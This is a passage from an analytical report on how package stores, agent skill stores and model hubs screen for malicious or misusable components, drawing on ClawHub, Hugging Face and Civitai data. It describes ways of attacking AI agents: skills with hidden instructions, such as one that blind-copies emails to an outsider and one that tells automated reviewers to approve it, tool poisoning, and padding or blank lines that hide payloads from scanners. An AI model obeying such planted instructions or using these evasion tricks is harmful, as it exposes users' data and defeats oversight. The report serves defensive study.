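Users can protect themselves by refusing to install any version younger than a set number of days. If somebody discovers an attack and the repository removes the bad version during the wait, the user never receives it. The JavaScript tool pnpm added a setting for this in September 2025.

In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff tallied ten attacks on widely used software. Eight came to light less than a week after the first malicious release, so waiting seven days before installing new releases would have blocked them. Waiting 14 days would have blocked nine. The exception was a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, which went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. Woodruff chose well-known attacks, and attacks on popular software tend to come to light quickly, so the tally overstates how well waiting would work for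 obscure packages.

Of the Chrome extensions that Google took down in the study by Moreno and colleagues, 4% disappeared within a week and 13% within a month. A seven-day wait would therefore have protected users from very few of them. For an extension that stays up for 282 days, the wait removes only the first seven days of exposure, about 2.5%.

Waiting a week to install a new package helps only if someone else finds attacks in the meantime. If only victims discovered attacks and everyone waited, both the first victim and the discovery would come a week later. Woodruff argues that security firms find many attacks by scanning packages as they appear. They have a commercial reason to be first, since a discovery advertises their products. Scanning works less well on a package that behaves normally until a chosen date or attacks only a particular company.

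Like a waiting period at the hub, this rule delays repairs. A tool can make an exception for updates that fix a publicly listed vulnerability, but only if the list comes from someone other than the package's publisher. Otherwise an attacker could call any malicious release a security fix.

Among AI components, a waiting period makes sense for model files and for skills that contain everything they need. It would not have helped against AIR's skill, and it does not help with a remote tool server, because both can become harmful without a new release.

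### What the counts leave out

The table puts the four measures side by side for the stores with the best figures.

| | Apple's App Store | Chrome Web Store | PyPI and npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before release | Automated scan, then a person | Automated scan, then a person reads the listing; code inspection in some cases | Almost none |
| Share refused | 23% of submissions in 2025 | No recent figure | Almost none |
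| Known harmful releases | 90,608 removals for fraud in 2025 | 10,426 removals for malware, July 2020 to May 2023 | No comparable total |
| Time before removal | Not published | Median of 282 days for malware | Hours for several attacks on popular packages in 2025 |

Attacks on popular packages may end sooner than malicious extensions do partly because outsiders can easily download and scan every new package. If so, hubs have a reason to keep their files open to researchers even if they also screen the files themselves. But the rows measure slightly different things. Apple's fraud removals may include apps that steal nothing from a phone but trick users into paying. Google's malware label is also unreliable, since Moreno and colleagues found that Google had labelled some nearly identical wallpaper extensions as malware, others as policy violations and others as minor violations.

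All the counts leave out harm that nobody has found. Edge is a rare case where this gap can be estimated, because Google had already identified the malicious publishers. Chaudhry and colleagues matched 79 extensions that Google had removed for malware with versions in the Edge store. Of these, 43 had left the Edge store at some point, and the researchers showed that 11 others were malicious and still there. If Microsoft removed all 43 for malware, it caught 43 of 54, or about 80%. The true figure may well be lower, because some publishers may have withdrawn their extensions themselves and the researchers' comparison of code could have missed malicious extensions that were still in the store. The calculation also covers only malware that Google had found, so it excludes any that both stores missed.

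These measurements also leave out publishers whom screening deters. Google blocked 2.28 million apps from Google Play in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. Over the same years, the number of accounts it banned fell from 333,000 to 158,000 to 80,000. The earlier figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google credits its protections with discouraging bad publishers. The numbers would also have fallen if those publishers had learned to pass the checks, or if Google had begun warning developers about violations before they submitted an app, which it also does.

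A thief deterred by one store may also have moved to another with weaker checks, so bad uploads can fall at the first store and rise at the second. A fall is stronger evidence that a rule works if it begins on the day the store changes only that rule and bad uploads do not rise at neighbouring stores.

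## Measurements of agent skill and tool stores

In February 2026, after reports of hundreds of malicious skills in its store, ClawHub began scanning the skills it publishes. Until then, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account (Snyk, 2026). Judging whether scanning helped requires knowing how many harmful skills ClawHub carried before and after, but published figures for the share of harmful skills in skill stores range from under 1% to nearly half. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each team counted as harmful.

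### Skills that people confirmed as malicious

*clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports the security firm Koi's audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. A Koi researcher checked every finding. Koi judged 341 skills (12%) malicious and traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to install something else first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs can't look inside, and Mac users got a command that fetched a program for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

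Criminals rent that program, Atomic Stealer, for $500 to $1,000 a month. Spread over 335 skills, one month's rent is $3 or less per skill. The thief in the earlier example paid more, $5 per attempt, and kept trying even though the check caught 90% of bad uploads.

The 12% is a poor guide to how many publishers are malicious, because the attackers uploaded many near-copies, including 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's. A store that compared each upload with one known bad skill could have stopped most of them. By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but the store had grown to more than 10,700 skills in total, so the share had fallen below 8%. Koi did not say whether a person had checked the later finds. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, cites a higher early figure from the antivirus company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it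 analysed in the first weeks.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh in the same month. Its detectors found at least one flaw in 1,467 skills (36.8%) and a critical flaw in 534 (13.4%). Human reviewers then checked hundreds of skills and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of all those scanned. The 76 is a minimum, since Snyk's staff did not read every skill. In the headline of its post, Snyk calls all 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that number includes skills whose developers had carelessly left a password in the files.

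Snyk argues that its 534 critical cases represent real risk, because the same detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. But a detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless skills would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100, and it would wrongly flag about 120 skills in the full sample. Hobbyists' skills may also be more unusual than popular ones, and so more likely to be wrongly flagged.

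The lowest confirmed share of malware comes from Firmis Labs, a small firm that scanned all 40,059 skills on ClawHub in early 2026. Its *State of AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that 6,943 skills (17.3%) matched at least one of the firm's 324 rules. The firm individually verified 89 serious findings, of which 59 were exposed passwords or keys and 16 were test files. The other 14 were active malware, or about one skill in 2,900.

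### What the stores' scanners flag

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills in early 2026 from GitHub and three skill stores, ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. The stores' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub's skills may be riskier, since 44% of them contain scripts, compared with at most 16% elsewhere. But the stores also used different scanners. SkillsDirectory applied more than 50 fixed rules, while ClawHub combined VirusTotal with a language model's judgement.

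To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran the same tools on ClawHub and Skills.sh. A Cisco scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills on ClawHub and 14.0% of those on Skills.sh. GPT-5.3, a language model, flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. Both tools flagged a larger share of ClawHub's skills, but the gap was much smaller than in the stores' own figures.

The scanners also flagged different skills as bad. Of the 27,111 skills on Skills.sh that all five tools had examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five. If a store counts a skill as bad whenever any scanner flags it, adding scanners can raise the total but never lower it.

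At least one of the store's scanners flagged 19.3% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 45.9% of the repositories contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installations, the share was 61.4%. A large, well-known project that publishes many skills is more likely to have at least one flagged.

### Reading flagged skills in context

A skill that reads a password file looks alarming on its own but ordinary inside a project whose program needs that password. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore considered skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated as seriously risky, and randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and its source repository. They could download 2,887 of the repositories. A language model compared each skill with the surrounding code and documentation. The repository looked suspicious and was not a security tool in only 15 cases (0.52%). The analysis cost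 about one cent per skill.

This is good evidence that most flags on Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub are false alarms. It is weaker evidence about ClawHub, because the researchers had to leave out its skills, which are stored without a repository and so had no context to read. The 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it doesn't show what share of all skills are malicious.

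The method may miss some malicious skills too. The model read at most 200 lines of each skill's instructions and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes 56 malicious skills that placed the harmful line after 78 to 825 blank lines, so the model could easily stop before reaching it. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories harmless, but finding no malicious repositories among 18 would not be surprising even if one in ten were malicious.

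An attacker can also put a malicious skill in a genuine developer's repository, where the surrounding code would tend to make it look trustworthy. In November 2026 AIR, the security firm that had planted its own test skill, reported a campaign of fake "improved" copies of popular coding skills that installed a Windows password stealer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), AIR counted 487 public repositories carrying the malware. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of another repository), and 20 belonged to real developers and had been altered with a stolen GitHub token.

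### Three scanners on the same 67,453 skills

ClawHub's own data show the same disagreement on a larger scale. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compares three scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills, using a copy of the store from 31 May 2026. The researchers work for OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

VirusTotal checks bundled files with about 70 antivirus engines. A pattern scanner looks for dangerous code and text, such as commands that delete files. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines the actions a skill's instructions call for and how much authority they require. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the skills, the pattern scanner 6.6% and SkillSpector 48.7%. Together they flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 by all three.

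ClawScan, the ClawHub system that weighs the scanners' results, labeled 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. These labels come almost entirely from an AI model, GPT-5.5, not people. A different model, or different instructions to GPT-5.5, could move thousands of skills between "clean" and "suspicious".

Koc and colleagues describe the "suspicious" label only as advice to review a skill before trusting it. One skill with this label controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but its documentation does not properly disclose that it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram. The "malicious" label covers more than theft. ClawScan gave it to a browser skill that openly promotes ways around websites' defences against bots, although the skill may not harm the person who installs it.

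ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it judges malicious but can leave suspicious ones available with a warning. If it blocked both groups, it would block about 124 suspicious skills for every malicious one.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners specialise. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, and SkillSpector flagged only 14. But 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result, which weakens the comparison, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 skills it assessed. VirusTotal's 73% is not a reliable catch rate either, because ClawScan saw VirusTotal's results before labelling the skills. In 50 cases no scanner flagged the skill, and ClawScan reached its verdict from other information, such as the skill's origin.

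A small test gives a better idea of how often SkillSpector is wrong. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran it without its optional language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their firm used or might install. They read all 276 of its high-risk or critical findings and found nothing malicious. Seven findings accurately described risky settings, and the other 269 were false positives. Some flagged skills quoted a typical attack to tell the agent to ignore it.

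SkillSpector blocked nine of ten malicious skills written for the test. With so few trials, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and real attackers may hide their instructions better.

### How the counts fit together

The table lists the counts for ClawHub alone. All come from the first five months of 2026.

| What the count covers | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
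| Malicious, each confirmed by a researcher, early February | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Malicious by the same firm's count, 16 February | over 10,700 | under 8% |
| Flagged by VirusTotal, March | 12,213 | 36.2% |
| Flagged by OpenClaw's own scanner, March | 14,244 | 41.9% |
| Matched at least one of a firm's 324 rules | 40,059 | 17.3% |
| Active malware, individually verified by the same firm | 40,059 | 0.03% |
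| Suspicious by ClawHub's verdict, 31 May | 67,453 | 37.8% |
| Malicious by ClawHub's verdict, 31 May | 67,453 | 0.3% |

The high figures all count warnings. Counts of malicious skills range from 12% down to less than 1%. Even a single scanner's results were unstable, as the share of skills that VirusTotal flagged fell from 36% in March to 8% at the end of May. The number it flagged rose from 4,421 to 5,225, while the number of skills it had results for grew more than fivefold. The rate may have fallen because VirusTotal changed how it judges skills or because the newer skills were safer.

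Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. ESET flagged about 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and more than 3,000 (0.3%) as malicious.

VirusTotal's October post gives a much higher share, 6,637 malicious skills out of 35,878, or 18.5%. But these were skills people had submitted to VirusTotal, and people often submit files because they already distrust them. The total also includes demonstrations, such as a skill that hid an instruction to open the calculator, which researchers use as a harmless way to prove that an attack works.

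Malicious skills plausibly made up about a tenth of ClawHub at the worst moment and well under 1% of large collections a few months later. The later figures cover only publicly available skills, not those a store had already refused or removed. The malicious share of uploads, which a store needs to know to decide how much to spend on screening, must therefore be higher than 0.3%, but these counts don't show how much higher.

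### ClawHub after scanning began

ClawHub responded to ClawHavoc with four layers of screening, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). The store searched code for known dangerous patterns, searched the instructions for five kinds of text meant to hijack an agent, asked a language model for an overall assessment, and sent files to VirusTotal. Tencent thought this could stop crude attacks like ClawHavoc, in which the malicious command appears in the document itself.

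The share of malicious skills fell afterwards, partly because the store grew. If ClawHub had removed nothing and no new malicious skills had arrived after 16 February, the 824 that Koi found would have fallen to 1.2% of the store by the end of May. ClawHub's model judged only 0.3% of skills malicious, which suggests that removals or blocked uploads also helped. The comparison is rough, because Koi's researchers and ClawHub's model may have used different criteria for calling a skill malicious.

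Unit 42 searched ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the store's scans had missed. It reported them, and OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had examined, so its result does not show how often the scans miss attacks.

Two of the five posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. They reused the ClawHavoc template, including its false prerequisite, but put the harmful command on an outside web page. As of mid-May, ClawHub's audit had passed one and had no verdict on the other.

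A third skill, omnicogg, put its harmful command at the top of a file and then added 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Cohen (2026) described the skill publicly in *Anatomy of a Deception*, written for the security firm JFrog, on 6 March, 19 days after it appeared. Unit 42 could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub had more than two months to act on the published warning, so its failure to remove the skill had nothing to do with the quality of its scanners.

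The other two skills contained no malware in the usual sense. One gave advice on banks and brokers, but each time it was used, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to buy a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. A scanner that looks for code that steals passwords would not flag either skill. Users of the first might never learn that they had a complaint, so liability would also do little against it.

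By October, 62% of the 6,637 malicious skills VirusTotal had found contained no code and relied on plain-language instructions. One emailing skill contained instructions to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Another, presented as a tool for checking an agent's memory for hidden text, contained hidden text itself. It ended with a note telling automated reviewers that it was safe and that they should approve it. ClawHub's verdict comes from a language model, the kind of reviewer such a note targets.

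VirusTotal found deliberate concealment in only 90 of these skills, or 1.4%, so a person who read the files of the others could have seen the harmful instruction. But the instruction often looks routine, and few users read the files.

The counts so far give equal weight to a skill with no users and one with a million. Zenity (2026), another security firm, announced in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, one family of them had 1.7 million downloads. The attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that steals login details, so some of those downloads may have come before the skills became harmful. One user or automated system can also download a skill many times. Even so, the figure fits what Google's researchers found in the Chrome Web Store, where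 fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection did most of the damage.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell protection. Zenity launched a free scanning service along with its findings. Palo Alto Networks now offers Koi's product, so Koi and Unit 42 are not fully independent sources. The totals are more doubtful than the individual cases, because the firms named the skills they found or described the attacks in enough detail for others to check, and OpenClaw confirmed the five skills Unit 42 found by deleting them.

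### Tool servers and GPTs

A remote tool server is harder to measure than a skill because its code stays on the publisher's machine. Outsiders can see only the descriptions of its tools and the answers it returns. An agent reads those descriptions to decide which tool to use, and it may obey an instruction hidden in them, an attack known as tool poisoning.

SkillSpector's warnings give a rough idea of how often such risks arise when skills direct agents to tools. It flagged 5,084 of the 67,453 ClawHub skills for tool poisoning and 9,641 for access beyond what the task needs. ClawHub judged 1,621 of the first group and 4,593 of the second to be clean. Because these warnings apply to skills, they are not a count of bad servers.

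Attackers also publish fake tool servers outside the stores. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that the company Island found thousands of malicious GitHub repositories posing as agent skills and MCP servers.

Koc and colleagues cite a study of hundreds of early ChatGPT plugins, which raised privacy and safety concerns because outside developers wrote them and ChatGPT relied on the developers' own descriptions. OpenAI later replaced plugins with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people can share in its GPT Store, and then added apps built on MCP. OpenAI reviews GPTs and apps before listing them, but both can call a server that the publisher runs. The publisher can change the server's behaviour after the review, so this review has the same weakness as Amazon's review of voice apps.

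### What each store checks

The stores differ in whom they let publish, what they examine and whether a bad result keeps a component out.

| Store | Who can publish | Check before or at listing |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | Pattern scan, VirusTotal, SkillSpector, then a language model's verdict; malicious skills blocked |
| Skills.sh | Anyone, without an account | Results from three outside scanners, shown to users |
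| SkillsDirectory | Anyone with a GitHub account | Moderation and more than 50 fixed rules |
| Anthropic's directory | Developers with verified contact details | Review against its rules, with a test account |
| MCP Registry | Owner of a GitHub account or web domain | Proof of the right to use the name; almost no moderation |

Skills.sh has no submission step. It lists a skill when somebody installs it with the store's command-line tool and usage reporting is switched on. Its three scanners come from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. In late November 2026, one of the fake coding skills that AIR had found was still listed and had passed all three scans.

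Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory also send users to GitHub for the files, which creates a risk that scanning the files cannot remove. When a developer changes their GitHub user name, a stranger may be able to register the old one and put new files at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven vulnerable repositories containing 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. They registered the old names themselves to keep attackers out, and recommended that both stores keep their own copies of the files, as ClawHub does.

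ClawHub can do more to its copies, but in May 2026 it still lacked the basic safeguard of signing each skill that passes its checks. Koc and colleagues propose this as a final step, so that a user's software could confirm that the files match the ones ClawHub examined.

In February 2026, Anthropic opened a marketplace of skills and plugins for its model Claude to companies on its Team plan, which covers 2 to 150 people. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began scanning these add-ons for malicious code, but only for companies on its Enterprise plan, which is for larger customers. Anthropic tells everyone else to read the code themselves. The scan is separate from the review that outside developers go through to enter Anthropic's directory.

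The Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so an accounting firm with ten employees would have to pay for twice as many people as it has. Such a firm is also less likely to employ anyone who can read a script and recognise a theft. Cost probably doesn't explain the restriction, since Holzbauer and colleagues analysed skills with a language model for about a cent each. If Anthropic had to pay for its customers' losses, it would have a strong reason to scan add-ons for small firms too.

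## Case studies of model hubs

Hubs need different controls for model files that carry hostile code and for models that work as described but can be misused. A hub can inspect a file for hostile code, but an image generator tuned to imitate a real woman causes harm only when someone uses it against her.

### Model files that run code

To load a model, a program needs its weights and a description of how to arrange them. Python's pickle format stores a sequence of instructions that rebuild the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these instructions can import and call functions installed on the computer. An ordinary file calls functions that assemble the layers of a neural network, but a malicious file can call one that runs system commands.

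Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout. The loader has no instructions to follow, so an attacker has far less to exploit. Pickle files can run code, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* warns that files for Keras, a machine-learning library, can too.

Safer formats have not replaced pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based model files. The publishers included NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, and one OpenAI file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

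### What Hugging Face's checks find

Hugging Face's pickle scan lists the functions each file imports and labels the file safe, caution or unsafe. Other scans look for known malware and for passwords or keys that publishers left in their files. The security firms Protect AI and JFrog supply further scans, and VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would appear on the hub's file pages. Hugging Face notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious", and it mostly shows users the scan results and lets them decide.

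For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a tool that loads and runs each model on an isolated machine and records its requests to the operating system. Of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, they confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models from two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle.

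Most of the 41 malicious models were probably demonstrations. More than 30 had names that openly referred to an exploit or a way past a scanner, and 35 had no downloads. Ali and Case identified two as real malware. One was disguised as a language model whose weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its file held only 10 kilobytes. It gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they found it. The other collected information about the user's machine and sent it to outside servers. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real malware, for a total of four in about 329,000 models.

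Hugging Face's scanner had fully flagged only six of the first 41 models and partly flagged one more. When Ali and Case ran PickleScan, the tool behind the hub's pickle scan, they caught 23, so the hub may have been using an older version or different settings. All six fully flagged models were still available in September, including the one that sent out information about the user's machine, but 12 unflagged ones were gone. One of the 12 was the remote-control malware, which Hugging Face removed within two days of hearing about it. Nine of the other 11 came from a single account, whose owner may have deleted them.

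Blocking every flagged file would also block many harmless ones. Ali and Case ran four ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the models, and at least one scanner flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, or about 70 false positives for each real detection. Their own tool found only five of those eight, so the total of 41 is too low. Among popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had labelled 21 files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution", but manual inspection found nothing malicious in the 21. Most of the 21 were object-detection models that used a function attackers also use.

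Newer methods raise fewer false alarms. Ali and Case's tool flagged none of 252 harmless files in a separate test, but it can miss code that waits for a certain date or input, and it does not detect attacks aimed at Windows. Qin and colleagues trace a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then ask a language model whether they serve any purpose in rebuilding the stored model. Their method caught all 92 malicious files in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, although they assembled the test set themselves.

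Ali and Case's scan takes a median of 12 seconds per model, and one machine can process about 4,900 models a day. The 105,000 models arrived at about 2,500 a day. Even allowing for download time and very large files, Hugging Face could probably hold each new model until it had passed such a scan, as ClawHub does with skills.

A hub could also refuse pickle files altogether. Like Chrome's rule that an extension must contain all its code, this would spare reviewers from judging the publisher's intentions. The owners of the 9.3% of popular repositories that still use pickle would have to convert their files. Some chose pickle because it can rebuild complex objects that a data-only format cannot hold.

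### Judging a model by its use

A deepfake generator stored as Safetensors passes all these checks. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a hub can judge such a model by its intended use, its realised use or its potential use, and they compare these to legal tests based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. Reviewers can often infer the intended use from a title and description, but they have to follow what happens outside the hub to learn about realised use. Judging potential use requires the skill to test the model.

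Hugging Face developed its approach partly in public. Its first terms of service, in 2021, did little more than forbid unlawful or misleading uploads. During the dispute over GPT-4chan, a model trained on extremist forum posts, staff explained on the model's discussion page that they could find no licence or access restriction that would limit it to research. Hugging Face then published rules for comments and invited public discussion on how to treat models. In June 2023 it replaced these rules with a policy that considers where a model came from, how its developer handles it and how people have used it.

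Licences are one of Hugging Face's main tools. Some publishers use OpenRAIL licences, which forbid uses such as predicting criminality or making realistic images of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. The share of the hub's repositories with such a licence rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to 9.8% in January 2023. A licence gives the hub a reason to remove a derivative that violates its terms, but it does not stop someone from downloading the original and ignoring the conditions.

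Hubs can also cite licences to justify removals that have little to do with safety. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model apparently made to imitate Xi Jinping singing, because the underlying software's licence prohibited political activity. Many countries would protect such satire. In 2021 GitHub received a request to remove similar voice models on the ground that they broke Chinese law, and it seems to have left many of them available in Europe. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a hub should volunteer to enforce whatever conditions a developer writes.

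Gated access lets a publisher on Hugging Face require users to accept a licence and provide contact details before they download a model, but the hub did not verify those details when Gorwa and Veale wrote. Meta went further with its language model Llama 2 by supplying a list of approved users. GitHub restricted a popular face-swapping tool to logged-in users in 2018 and apparently dropped the restriction the next year.

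Two other GitHub cases show how hard it is to separate a tool from its misuse. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a video downloader, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email server software, which hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers objected because they publish such code to test defences. After consulting them, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks. The rule covers conduct that GitHub can observe on its own systems and still allows researchers to study the code.

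### Deepfake models on Civitai

Civitai, a hub for image models that opened in late 2022, had much weaker rules at first. Its staff said they had copied their terms of service from a standard template. In mid-2023 it banned sexual depictions of real people and began to scan uploaded images automatically. A person reviewed new images from a model only if the publisher had marked the model as representing a real person or a minor, which gave anyone planning to break the rule a reason not to mark it.

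*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the fullest count of models made to produce realistic images of a particular person. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, almost all of them of this kind. They had almost 15 million downloads. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. One user had uploaded 975 of the models.

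They also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models built on two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Image models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Made to imitate a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Share among Stable Diffusion models | 0.3% | 11% |
| Share among Flux models | 14.5% | 35% |

About 96% of the imitation models depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues used different popularity thresholds for the two hubs, so the comparison between them is rough. They produced no images themselves, and the models' descriptions do not show how many users made sexual images.

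The hubs' rules explain part of the gap between them. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people represented, although it still had nearly 200 such models. Civitai's policy on real people mainly governed the images on display, so a publisher could upload a model of an actress with modest sample pictures and leave users to generate sexual ones. Some publishers hinted at this use, and 14.5% of the celebrity models had the word "sexy" among their tags.

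Payment companies then forced Civitai to change its rules in 2025. The hub banned several kinds of sexual content, made models of real people harder to find and stopped people earning money from them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, and in May 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai had lost the processor and would pause card payments from 23 May.

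On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site was removing all models and images of real people, even those suitable for all ages. It called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Maiberg's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025) reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reports that another hub, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted celebrity and pornographic models in July under similar pressure.

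In Kraakman's terms, the payment companies were gatekeepers, because they could withhold something that Civitai needed. Within days, their pressure led to a ban that press reports since 2023 had not brought about. But a payment company has little reason to protect harmless uses, and the ban covered innocent portraits as well as sexual deepfakes. This pressure also works only on hubs that depend on card payments for such content.

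### Why removal fails for copied models

Civitai gave publishers a short period to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Such notice is fair to publishers, but it also gives other people time to make copies. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord, downloaded models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* counted more than 5,000 there. The article cites researchers in Zurich who found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so very roughly a tenth as many had reappeared on this one hub within about two months.

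Hubs could share the digital fingerprints of files they delete, so that other hubs could block exact copies. A publisher can defeat this by changing the file slightly. Blocking also doesn't affect copies on users' own machines, and people had downloaded Civitai's celebrity models almost 15 million times before the ban. Similarly, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, in 2019, but several were still on the site in autumn 2023.

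Removal also fails when the original model is open, because users can make a new imitation model. Hawkins and colleagues report that this takes about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Deleting a model of an actress therefore does little to stop a determined user. It does even less to protect a woman whose former partner has his own photographs of her, because he may never upload his model anywhere.

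Developers cannot recall an open model either. Meta at first gave its language model LLaMA only to researchers, but somebody soon put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In July 2025 Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, changed its terms to prohibit sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would no longer run in Civitai's image generator. Copies on home computers kept working.

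Removal still has some value. Most people who want a deepfake are probably less persistent than the archivists, and Civitai had offered them searchable names, sample pictures and an easy way to generate images. Maiberg expected the ban to make nonconsensual pornography harder to produce, at least temporarily. Nobody has measured how many fewer images people made.

For an open model, then, the most important decision comes before the first download, and the original model deserves more scrutiny than each derivative. But reviewers at that stage have to judge potential use, which is the hardest kind to judge. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, but users may be able to undo this with further training. Gorwa and Veale describe research on making such limits harder to undo, but developers would have to specify the harms in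 advance. If the possible harm is grave enough, the only dependable check is not publishing the weights.

### The cost of a strict gate

Screening models for misuse before release would stop far more harmless models than harmful ones. Suppose Hugging Face had required the publisher of every image model in the Oxford sample to prove that it did not imitate a real person without consent. For each publisher whose model did, about 25 publishers whose models did not would also have had to provide proof. On Civitai, the ratio would have been about four to one. Extending the requirement to other kinds of misuse would cover most of Hugging Face's 3 million models, including translation systems and medical classifiers whose publishers may be students.

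Reviewers would also lose their best evidence if publishers stopped naming models after the people they imitate, as they would if such names led to rejection. Hawkins and colleagues could identify so many imitation models because publishers had named them this way. Maiberg notes that automated systems cannot recognise a model of somebody who is not famous. Some publishers would leave for hubs without rules. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, a network built so that no company could remove its models.

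They conclude that hubs cannot analyse every model for every harm and should not try. They propose standard forms that list the evidence a hub needs before it acts on a complaint, so that researchers and victims can supply some of the knowledge that a small company lacks. The forms would help with known misuse, but a victim would still have to discover the model first.

Screening before release is easier to defend when it covers only a few kinds of model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs demand evidence of consent before hosting a model that depicts a real person. Most publishers would face no new requirement. Hiding the subject's identity would break a clear rule, so the hub could close the publisher's account without proving misuse. Civitai's record on child abuse imagery gives some support to this approach. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material,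 and it removed another five to ten models a month. The Oxford researchers found no model there designed to make realistic images of minors, but they judged by names and descriptions and would have missed a disguised one.

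## Studies of what happened when the rules changed

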